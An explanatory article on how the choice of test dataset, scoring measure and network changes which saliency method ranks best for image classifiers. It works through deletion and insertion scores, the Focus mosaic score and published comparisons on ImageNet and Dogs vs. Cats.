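# How the choice of test images changes which saliency method looks best

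## How are saliency methods scored and ranked?

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, the same size as an image, that records how much each pixel mattered to an image classifier's output. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image. A saliency method, or attribution method, is a procedure that produces such a map for a given classifier, image and class, and researchers have published dozens. Developers use the maps to find out why a classifier made a mistake. A doctor might use one to check which part of a scan led to a computer's diagnosis.

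Saliency methods often disagree. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared the maps that different methods gave for the same 1,000 photographs and found an average correlation of 0.48 on one network and 0.22 on another. Anyone who wants an explanation therefore has to choose a method. To help with that choice, papers score each method on some hundreds or thousands of test images, usually from one or two datasets, and rank the methods by average score. Readers then apply the top-ranked method to different kinds of pictures, so it matters whether the ranking depends on the test images.

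### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. In a two-class problem, a logit of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. If the dog logit drops to −1, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.98, even though the cat logit is still 3. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits for this reason. Many later papers score saliency maps by the probability, but *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) used the logit, so scores with the same name can be on different scales.

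### The methods that recur

The oldest method in common use is the plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for deep image classifiers. It measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly, and uses the magnitude of that rate as the pixel's importance. Computing the whole saliency map takes one backward pass through the network.

A slope can mislead where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Two methods try to repair this:

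- Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.
- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from a baseline image, typically black, and adds up the gradients along a straight line from there to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and baseline values. The attributions sum exactly to the difference between the classifier's output on the image and its output on the baseline.

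SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation address another problem, the noisy look of gradient maps. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. The noise is typically 10–20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. At each rectifier (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input), it lets a signal through only if both the signal and the unit's input are positive.

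Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, usually the last. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient for the class and adds the grids together. It then discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image, so its maps look like soft blobs.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this down to the pixels, and in its exact form the total relevance stays the same at every layer. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP reduces to Input×Gradient in networks with piecewise-linear units, provided the calculation includes the bias terms. A results table may therefore list LRP and Input×Gradient separately even though they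 are nearly the same method.

The remaining methods need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion, which dates back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), slides a blank patch across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of patches, and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses, using each patch's weight in that model as its importance. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high.

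### Scoring without an answer key

Nobody has the correct saliency map for a trained network, because that would require already knowing what the network used. Human outlines of the object are an imperfect substitute, since the network may use evidence outside them. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a map that correctly marked the road would lose points for falling outside the car's box. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 partly in the missing stroke on the left, where there is no ink to outline.

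Researchers want to measure faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the classifier used, as opposed to what looks sensible to people. Without an answer key, they usually alter the image and measure how the classifier's output changes. In deletion, the evaluator removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and runs the classifier again after each step. If the map is faithful, the class probability should fall sharply early on. In insertion, the evaluator starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so the probability should rise early. Each method's score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels changed. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

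Pixels can be removed most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF), abbreviations that Samek and colleagues and their successors made standard. Deletion as described above uses MoRF. With LeRF, a good map keeps the probability high for longer, so a higher area is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a LeRF "deletion score", so its best method has the highest number, while in most papers the best method has the lowest. Blacking out the least relevant pixels first produces the same images, in reverse order, as adding the most relevant pixels first to a black canvas, so LeRF deletion and insertion have the same area over the full range.

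In practice they seldom match, because evaluators use different removal values, meaning whatever replaces a removed pixel. Black, the dataset's mean colour, blur and random noise are common. Petsiuk and colleagues chose zeros for deletion, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they chose a blurred starting image, because the classifier may classify an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that changing the removal value reorders the methods under deletion.

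Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more basic objection before the deletion score became popular. A half-erased photograph resembles nothing in the training data, so the probability may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the evaluator removed the right evidence. They tried but failed to devise a test that could separate this effect from a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. Deletion and insertion scores, and any ranking based on them, are therefore indirect evidence about faithfulness.

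### One image, five steps

In this invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.90 for "cat". Methods A and B each produce a map. For each map, the evaluator removes the photograph's pixels in five equal steps, most relevant first.

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, order from method A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
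| Probability, order from method B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Write $p_0$ for the probability before any removal, $p_k$ for the probability after step $k$, and $K$ for the number of steps. The trapezoidal rule gives the area as

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

For method A, the five averages of neighbouring points are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05. They add up to 1.325, and dividing by 5 gives a deletion score of 0.265. The same calculation gives 0.455 for method B. Method A has the better (lower) score on this image because its first two steps removed most of what the classifier needed.

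Some papers, including one by Gevaert and colleagues, take the plain mean of $p_1$ to $p_K$ instead of using trapezoids. That gives 0.18 and 0.37. Both scores drop by 0.085, so the gap between the methods is still 0.19. The drop is always the same for every method when the evaluator removes every pixel, because all the curves for one image then have the same start and end points.

Many evaluators change only some of the pixels. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) cites studies that changed only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them, and Gevaert and colleagues stopped deletion at 15% to keep the damaged images closer to real ones. Stopping early favors methods that get the top few pixels right, because the order of the rest doesn't affect the score. It can also change how methods rank. In a breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*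 (2026), Grad-CAM had the best deletion performance overall, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better when only the highest-scored regions counted.

### From curves to a ranking

A single photograph proves little, so the evaluator repeats the procedure on $N$ images and averages the curves point by point:

$$\bar{p}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)$$

where $p_i(k)$ is the probability for image $i$ after step $k$. Each method ends up with one averaged curve, and the area under it equals the average of the areas for the single images. Sorting the methods by that area produces the ranking.

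Adding one test image can change which method has the better average, even when the methods stay the same. For example, if lower scores are better, method A might score 0.265 on the cat photograph and 0.40 on a second image, while method B scores 0.455 and 0.30. Each method does better on one image, but A leads with an average of 0.333 against 0.378 because it won by more. If the scores on a third image are again 0.40 and 0.30, the averages become 0.355 for A and 0.352 for B, and B takes the lead. With so few images, the gap of 0.003 would be much smaller than the standard error, which is the typical error in an average caused by having sampled only some images.

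Real evaluations use more images, but the number varies widely. *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (2021) averaged curves over 100 images from one dataset and 50 from another. Gevaert and colleagues used 256 per dataset. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 per dataset, which they called a compromise between representative results and computing time. A run with two settings took them about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

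The table that made deletion and insertion popular comes from Petsiuk and colleagues. These are their averages on ImageNet for ResNet50, a convolutional network that was already a standard choice in 2018:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |

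Both columns rank the methods in the same order, as did results from a second network, VGG16, but LIME beats Grad-CAM on deletion by only 0.0015. The paper's table gives a margin of error only for RISE, based on three runs with new random masks. That margin shows how much the masks affect the score, but we can't tell from it how much the choice of photographs does.

Deletion and insertion can rank methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50 against 0.28 for LRP, while LRP had the better deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044. One explanation, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that sharp maps do well on deletion because they identify the few decisive pixels immediately. Insertion favors spread-out maps because a classifier given a nearly empty image also benefits from secondary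 details. If so, part of a method's rank reflects how sharp or spread out its maps are.

The problem goes beyond these two scores. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that three established measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. One measure tests whether the selected features alone are enough to support the prediction, and another tests how much the prediction suffers without them. This is close to the difference between insertion and deletion. They conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral and needs its own justification.

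Researchers have kept using the scores anyway, often in combination. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its ImageNet results over black, mean-colour and blurred removal values. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and average the result over 1,000 ImageNet images and up to four networks, including the newer ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Their own method, Ra-NEM, came first of nine with 0.494. This is unsurprising because they trained it to maximise the area under these same curves, though it came only fifth on VGG16. Lower in the ranking, NEMt beats RISE by 0.423 to 0.422. Ranking treats this gap of 0.001 the same as the gap of 0.039 between first and second place.

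### Comparing two rankings

To check whether two datasets put the methods in the same order, researchers usually compute a rank correlation. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

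Suppose five methods rank A, B, C, D, E on one dataset and B, A, C, D, E on another. A and B each move one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. A reader who saw only the 0.9 would conclude that the rankings agree closely, even though a different method comes first on each dataset. Swapping D and E instead also gives 0.9, although hardly anyone would care about that change. The problem is worse for longer lists, and with 14 methods, as in the comparison by Gevaert and colleagues, swapping the top two leaves the correlation above 0.99. Nieradzik and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of methods that appear in the same order in both rankings. In the five-method example it is 0.8 whether the swap is at the top or the bottom. A rank correlation is therefore of little use for choosing a method unless the top places are reported with it.

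Spearman correlation is also used to compare two explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between explanations was below 0.5. This correlation measures how closely the methods agree on the order of an input's features, not whether the ranking of the methods themselves is stable.

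### The datasets

The datasets that matter most here differ in the number of classes a classifier has to tell apart.

| Dataset | Classes | What the classes are |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats | 2 | dog or cat |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | common animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | everyday objects, animals, plants and scenes |
| Food-101 | 101 | dishes |
| Places-365 | 365 | kinds of scene, such as a kitchen or a beach |
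| ImageNet | 1,000 | objects and animals, including more than a hundred dog breeds |

Besides class count, the datasets differ in image size and content. Images in the two CIFAR sets are 32 pixels on a side, while Gevaert and colleagues used images from Places-365 and ImageNet at 224 pixels on a side. Removing 15% of the pixels means removing about 150 from a small image and about 7,500 from a large one. Samek and colleagues found that saliency methods beat a random ordering of regions by much more on ImageNet than on two sets of scene photographs. They attributed this to clutter, since a scene has evidence for its class almost everywhere, whereas the background matters less in a picture of an object.

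Dogs vs. Cats is easy to confuse with Oxford-IIIT Pet because both consist of photographs of cats and dogs. Oxford-IIIT Pet has labels for 37 breeds, so a classifier trained on them has to distinguish a Siamese from a Birman, and the general shape of a cat doesn't help with that. A saliency score from the 37-way task therefore cannot replace one from the two-way task.

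## Does the best method change between ImageNet and Dogs vs. Cats?

Few papers score the same saliency methods on both Dogs vs. Cats and ImageNet, and two that do report different results. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) found a different best method on each dataset for two of its three networks. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2022) found the same leading methods in the same order on both datasets, but the order reversed between networks.

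Both studies used AlexNet and VGG16, and the first also used ResNet-18. All three are convolutional networks at least ten years old, and neither study covers vision transformers.

### The Focus score

To avoid the strange-looking pictures that deletion creates, Arias-Duart and colleagues leave every pixel unchanged and join four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic. Two photographs show a target class, and the other two come from other classes picked at random. In Dogs vs. Cats, a mosaic with "cat" as its target always has two cats and two dogs. Each photograph keeps the size the network trained on, 224 by 224 pixels, and only the seams between photographs look unusual.

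The evaluator then asks the saliency method to explain the target class on the whole mosaic. The Focus score is the share of the map's positive relevance that falls on the two target photographs:

$$F(m) = \frac{R_c(\text{img}_1) + R_c(\text{img}_2)}{R_c(m)}$$

Here $R_c$ is the sum of positive relevance for the target class $c$ over a region, and $m$ is the whole mosaic. If the target class is cat and a map has 4 and 3 units of relevance on the two cat photographs and 2 and 1 units on the two dog photographs, its Focus is 7/10, or 0.7. Randomly scattered relevance gives a Focus of about 0.5, because the target photographs fill half of the mosaic.

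The Focus score rests on the assumption that evidence for a class is more common in photographs of that class than in other photographs, which can fail for a single mosaic. In one ImageNet example, Grad-CAM put part of its relevance for "peacock" on the head of a common iguana, which has a round scale on its jowl that resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus was only 0.49, compared with 0.82 for a second mosaic of the same two classes in which the scale was hardly visible. The first map may still have been right, since the classifier could well have used the scale. Even a perfectly faithful map can therefore score below 1 when the classifier uses evidence from photographs of another class.

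Focus also doesn't measure where relevance falls inside a photograph. A map would score 1 if it marked only the carpet under both cats, or if it covered one cat and left out the other. Focus is a kind of precision, with no matching measure of recall. *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to a confusion matrix, from which an evaluator can calculate recall and other measures. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also counts negative relevance, and treats it as correct when it falls on photographs of other classes.

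A good measure of faithfulness should drop sharply when the network has learned nothing. To check this, Arias-Duart and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on 2,812 Dogs vs. Cats mosaics with "cat" as the target. The mean Focus was 0.94 for a trained VGG16 and 0.49 for one with random weights. In a further test on three networks, randomising only the top layer lowered the mean to about 0.5. They also found that scores were higher when the two target photographs were side by side, especially in the top row, so they placed the photographs at random in the main experiment.

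### Focus scores on both datasets

The main experiment covered six methods, three networks and four datasets. The datasets were Dogs vs. Cats, ImageNet, MAMe (museum artworks in 29 classes by medium) and MIT67 (67 kinds of indoor scene). The sixth method, Grad-CAM++, is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the network's internal grids using higher-order derivatives.

Arias-Duart and colleagues made 100 mosaics per class for the three smaller datasets (200 for Dogs vs. Cats, 2,900 for MAMe and 6,700 for MIT67) and 10 per class for ImageNet (10,000 in total). They ran LIME only on Dogs vs. Cats and MAMe because it was too slow for the others. LIME runs the network on 1,000 altered copies of each mosaic, so covering ImageNet would have taken 10 million runs per network.

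These are the mean Focus scores on the two datasets:

| Dataset and network | Grad-CAM | LRP | LIME | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats, AlexNet | 0.9101 | **0.9230** | 0.8883 | 0.7041 | 0.5113 | 0.5092 |
| Dogs vs. Cats, VGG16 | 0.9446 | 0.9526 | **0.9724** | 0.7574 | 0.5108 | 0.5035 |
| Dogs vs. Cats, ResNet-18 | 0.9725 | **0.9741** | 0.9735 | 0.7484 | 0.5037 | 0.4970 |
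| ImageNet, AlexNet | **0.7866** | 0.7345 | – | 0.6018 | 0.5342 | 0.5194 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | **0.8426** | 0.7914 | – | 0.6279 | 0.5637 | 0.5425 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.8792 | **0.8814** | – | 0.6885 | 0.6081 | 0.5827 |

Yes, the method with the highest average score across the three networks changes from Grad-CAM on ImageNet to LRP on Dogs vs. Cats. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM averages 0.836 and LRP is second at 0.802. On Dogs vs. Cats, LRP averages 0.950, followed by LIME at 0.945 and Grad-CAM at 0.942. Grad-CAM scores highest for two of the three networks on ImageNet, but for none of them on Dogs vs. Cats. It also scores highest for all three networks on both MAMe and MIT67.

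The rank correlations suggest much less change between the datasets. For the five methods run on both, Spearman's correlation between the two orders is 0.9 on AlexNet, 0.9 on VGG16 and 1 on ResNet-18. The first two are below 1 only because LRP and Grad-CAM swap first and second place.

Arias-Duart and colleagues called their results "rather consistent across tasks and architectures", which is fair as a description of how groups of methods rank. On both datasets, Grad-CAM and LRP are always well ahead of Grad-CAM++, which is always ahead of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The choice between these datasets therefore doesn't change which methods to avoid, but it does change which single method looks best.

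A developer who picked LRP because of Dogs vs. Cats and then used it on ImageNet could lose more than one who picked Grad-CAM because of ImageNet and used it on cats and dogs. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM leads LRP by about 0.05 on both AlexNet and VGG16. On Dogs vs. Cats, LRP leads Grad-CAM by 0.013 on AlexNet, 0.008 on VGG16 and 0.002 on ResNet-18, and with 200 mosaics such gaps could be sampling error. The largest loss from using Grad-CAM on Dogs vs. Cats would be 0.028, against LIME on VGG16.

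The groups also lie closer together on ImageNet. With every network, Grad-CAM and LRP score lower there than on Dogs vs. Cats, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad score higher. On ResNet-18, the gap between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad shrinks from 0.48 on Dogs vs. Cats to 0.30 on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are close to chance on Dogs vs. Cats but clearly above it on ImageNet with ResNet-18. The ImageNet results therefore show that these two methods carry some information about the class, which a reader might miss from the Dogs vs. Cats results alone.

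LIME is the hardest method to rank. It comes third, first and second on the three Dogs vs. Cats networks, and this study doesn't show where it would come on ImageNet. Its results on MAMe offer a hint. LIME's score drops from 0.97 on Dogs vs. Cats to 0.80 on MAMe with VGG16, and from 0.89 to 0.67 with AlexNet. On MAMe, Grad-CAM beats it on all three networks, and its scores vary more from mosaic to mosaic than any other method's. One reason for this variation may be that Arias-Duart and colleagues kept only the five most relevant patches of each LIME map, so one misplaced patch could lower the score a lot. They did not tune LIME's settings for MAMe, and say that this may have hurt its results.

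They attribute the changes at the top of the ranking to LRP and LIME doing best on accurate classifiers. Accuracy was 96–99% on Dogs vs. Cats and 36–64% on ImageNet, so the difference in accuracy, as well as the number of classes, could have changed the ranking.

The low scores of the two pixel-gradient methods also call for some caution, because Arias-Duart and colleagues skipped the post-processing that usually makes maps easier to view. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that smoothing the finished maps significantly improved some methods' performance. A grainy map can flip between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. Focus drops the negative values and keeps the positive ones, including those on the wrong photographs. Smoothing first would let neighbouring positive and negative values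 cancel, which might raise these methods' scores on both datasets.

### Removing a few hundred pixels

Ying and colleagues used a form of deletion instead. They took 1,000 photographs from Dogs vs. Cats and 1,000 from ImageNet, one for each ImageNet class. They tuned AlexNet and VGG16 until each network classified its dataset with 100% accuracy, so accuracy did not differ between the datasets.

Two experiments compared the methods. The first blacked out the highest-scored pixels, up to 1% of the image, and measured the average drop in the class probability, where a bigger drop was better. In an image 224 pixels on a side, 1% is about 500 pixels. This limit was chosen to keep the altered images close to the originals. The second experiment removed the lowest-scored pixels, up to 10% of the image, and a smaller drop was better.

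The study's own method, PANE (short for positive and negative excitation), was compared with five baselines: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Full-Grad (which combines gradients from all the network's layers) and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that weights the internal grids without gradients).

PANE starts from the fact that each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs. Suppose a unit's output is 1, made up of 2 and −1. The 2 has the same sign as the output and counts as positive excitation, while the −1 works against it and counts as negative excitation. PANE splits the weights of every layer in this way and then chains the layers together. With $P_1$ and $N_1$ for the positive and negative weights of one layer, and $P_2$ and $N_2$ for those of the next, the combined weights are

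$$P = P_2P_1 + N_2N_1, \qquad N = P_2N_1 + N_2P_1$$

The reasoning is that opposing something that opposes the output amounts to supporting the output. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives a positive map and a negative map. The main comparison used the positive map, and a later test used the sum of the two.

Ying and colleagues present PANE as independent of gradients, but the sum turns out to be a familiar object. Adding the two equations gives

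$$P + N = (P_2 + N_2)(P_1 + N_1)$$

and for each layer the positive and negative weights together are simply the layer's weights. In a network built from linear layers, rectifiers and max-pooling, such as AlexNet or VGG16, multiplying these weights through all the layers gives the ordinary gradient of the class logit, for every pixel whose value is not exactly zero. The combined map is therefore essentially the plain gradient with its sign kept. Guided Backpropagation is a close relative that differs from the gradient only at the rectifiers.

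Guided Backpropagation led the baselines in the first experiment on both datasets and both networks, and PANE's positive map usually came second. The combined map then beat Guided Backpropagation on AlexNet and lost to it on VGG16. These are the average probability drops after removing 1% of the pixels:

| Dataset and network | Guided Backpropagation | Combined map |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats, AlexNet | 0.127 | **0.447** |
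| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.496 | **0.756** |
| Dogs vs. Cats, VGG16 | **0.101** | 0.074 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | **0.541** | 0.421 |

For each network, the same method ranks best on both datasets at all ten removal levels from 0.1% to 1%, although switching from AlexNet to VGG16 reverses the order. The drops for Guided Backpropagation are about four to five times as large on ImageNet as on Dogs vs. Cats, partly because the probability is shared among a thousand classes instead of two. The margin between methods also changes with the dataset. On AlexNet, the combined map's drop is 3.5 times that of Guided Backpropagation on Dogs vs. Cats and 1.5 times on ImageNet.

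In the second experiment, Guided Backpropagation went from first place to last. Removing the pixels it scored lowest hurt the classifier so much that some of the method's curves ran off the bottom of the plots, again on both datasets and both networks. The paper suggests that the method may pick out pixels the network is sensitive to, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to its decision. For anyone choosing a method from these results, whether the evaluator removes the highest-scored or lowest-scored pixels matters more than whether the images come from ImageNet or Dogs vs. Cats.

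The combined map's results on VGG16 are also odd. On Dogs vs. Cats, Ying and colleagues also removed the pixels with the most negative scores, which should raise the probability of the class. On AlexNet it rose by at most 0.021. On VGG16 it fell by 0.083 at the 1% level, more than the 0.074 it fell when they removed the most positive pixels. The sign of a pixel's score was evidently a poor guide to how blacking out that pixel would change the probability.

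This is less surprising if the combined map is a gradient, because a gradient describes the effect of slight changes, and turning a pixel black is usually a much larger change. In another experiment, on AlexNet only, they lowered the selected pixels by a single step on the 0–255 scale and recorded whether the class logit fell. With the combined map, it fell for every Dogs vs. Cats image and for at least 99.8% of ImageNet images. With the positive map alone, which usually came second when pixels were turned black, it fell for fewer than half of the images on either dataset. The choice of dataset made almost no difference in this test.

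The last experiment used only Dogs vs. Cats, and its results again differed between the two networks. It started with small changes that would make a network misclassify an image, kept only those on the highest-scored 0.5–3% of pixels, and checked whether the network still made the mistake. The combined map chose better pixels than the positive map on AlexNet but did poorly on VGG16.

### Comparisons from 2025

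*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) comes close to repeating the comparison with newer methods. It uses a ResNet50 classifier and six datasets, including Dogs vs. Cats and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. Imagenette can't fully replace ImageNet here because it has only ten classes instead of a thousand.

They measured how much of an image a method has to keep for the classifier to give the same answer. They used a set of calibration images to find a score threshold where keeping only the pixels above it preserved the prediction 95% of the time. They then applied the threshold to new images and recorded the share of the image that remained. A smaller share is better because it means the method found the sufficient part of the image more precisely. They did this in four ways, two using single pixels and two using superpixels (patches of similar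 neighbouring pixels).

Three of the five methods belong to the SHAP family, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. KernelSHAP fits a separate simple model to each prediction, GradientSHAP is a randomised variant of Integrated Gradients, and FastSHAP trains a second network to produce the saliency maps directly. The other two are the plain gradient and Input×Gradient.

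FastSHAP ranked first and KernelSHAP last on both datasets in all four versions of the test. In the basic superpixel version, FastSHAP kept 36% of the image on Dogs vs. Cats and 37% on Imagenette, while KernelSHAP kept about 96% on both. The order of the methods between them differed across datasets only in the two superpixel versions. In the basic version, GradientSHAP was third and the plain gradient fourth on Dogs vs. Cats, and they swapped places on Imagenette. In the other version, these two methods swapped second and third place.

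FastSHAP lost its lead on Flowers 102, a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. In both superpixel versions it ranked fourth of five, and Input×Gradient ranked first. Flowers 102 had only 1,020 training images, against 23,500 for Dogs vs. Cats, which may have hurt FastSHAP more than the other methods because it has to be trained. Agreement between Dogs vs. Cats and ten ImageNet classes therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with a third dataset.

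Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, tested an AlexNet trained on a two-class cat and dog set, and a ResNet-50, a VGG and a vision transformer on ImageNet. They compared the usual ways of removing pixels with a new one, in which an image generator repaints the 10–50% of the image that the saliency map marks as most relevant to fit the classifier's second-choice class. A map does well if the classifier then switches to that class. In the two-class task, this means the generator has to paint a dog into a cat photograph.

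With the usual removal values, SmoothGrad came first for all the convolutional networks, on both ImageNet and Dogs vs. Cats. With the new test, Grad-CAM or Full-Grad did best. The winner therefore changed with the measure but not with the dataset. However, each convolutional network was tested on only one dataset, so opposite effects of network and dataset could have cancelled out. SmoothGrad's first place also conflicts with the Focus study, where it was near the bottom everywhere. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps do well under deletion because removing scattered pixels makes the image look unnatural. On the Dogs vs. Cats network, plain deletion, blur and mean colour were poor at separating real maps from random ones, so SmoothGrad's first place there is weak evidence that its maps are good.

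*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study with human participants, points to a larger effect of the dataset. Saliency maps helped people on a task with huskies and wolves, but no method beat the baseline on ImageNet. The regions that the methods highlighted for the two classes looked more alike on ImageNet, which may have given people little useful information. Insertion and deletion scores were poor predictors of how useful a method was to people.

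Other recent papers pair cats and dogs with a dataset other than ImageNet. *Explaning with trees* (2024) also uses CIFAR-10, and *Transforming gradient-based techniques into interpretable methods* (2024) also uses a two-class bird task. A method may also change slightly between datasets. In *Explaning with trees*, the occlusion patches are 14 pixels wide on cats and dogs and 4 pixels wide on the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

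### Where the two main studies agree

Only Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ appear in both the Focus study and the excitations study, so the two rankings can't be compared directly. They would probably differ on Guided Backpropagation, the best baseline in the excitations study. Ying and colleagues describe it as lacking sensitivity to class. If its maps are exactly the same for "cat" and "dog", its Focus scores for the two targets add up to 1, so it would average 0.5 on Dogs vs. Cats, which is no better than chance.

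In both studies, large differences between methods remain when the dataset changes. No method in either study was among the best on Dogs vs. Cats and among the worst on ImageNet by the same measure.

In both studies, the best method also depends on the network. In the excitations study, Guided Backpropagation comes first on some networks and the combined map on others. In the Focus study, changing the network affects the comparison between LRP and Grad-CAM about as much as changing the dataset. Moving from ImageNet to Dogs vs. Cats on VGG16 improves LRP's score relative to Grad-CAM's by 0.059, while moving from VGG16 to ResNet-18 on ImageNet improves it by 0.053. Either change is enough to put LRP ahead.

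## Why do two classes give different scores from a thousand?

The softmax function partly explains why probabilities fell so much further on ImageNet than on Dogs vs. Cats in the excitations study. To reach the same probability, the right class needs a much bigger lead over 999 other classes than over one, and the size of that lead affects how the probability falls as the evaluator removes pixels.

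### How class count bends the curve

Suppose the target class's logit is ahead of every other logit by the same amount $m$, called the margin. The softmax formula then simplifies to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, the probability is 0.5 when the margin is zero. With a thousand, it is already down to 0.5 when the margin is 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 999). The two curves have the same shape, but the second sits 6.9 logits further along.

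The next table shows a hypothetical example. Both classifiers start at a probability of 0.9975, which requires a margin of 6 with two classes and 12.9 with a thousand. Each removal step subtracts a quarter of the original margin.

| Share of margin left | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, 2 classes | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.953 | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| Probability, 1,000 classes | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.389 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

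Halving the margin lowers the probability by about 0.045 with two classes and about 0.61 with a thousand. The deletion scores are 0.877 and 0.463 respectively, even though the saliency map highlighted the same share of the evidence at every step. A lower deletion score on ImageNet than on a two-class dataset therefore doesn't show that a method works better on ImageNet.

The example assumes that each removal step takes the same share of the margin from both classifiers. If each step took the same number of logits instead, the curves would be identical at first. For example, losing 3 logits would lower both probabilities to 0.953. The curves would separate only after a loss of 6 logits, when the two-class classifier has no margin left and the thousand-class classifier still has 6.9 logits. Real networks need not follow either pattern.

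It also assumes that all the rivals are equally far behind, which is often wrong. The number of close rivals can matter more than the number of classes. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows a bird photograph to which a 200-species classifier gave a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. The other 198 species shared less than 0.05. For that photograph, the classifier was close to a two-class one, and the fulmar led the albatross by only 1.2 logits.

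### What the classifier makes of a blank image

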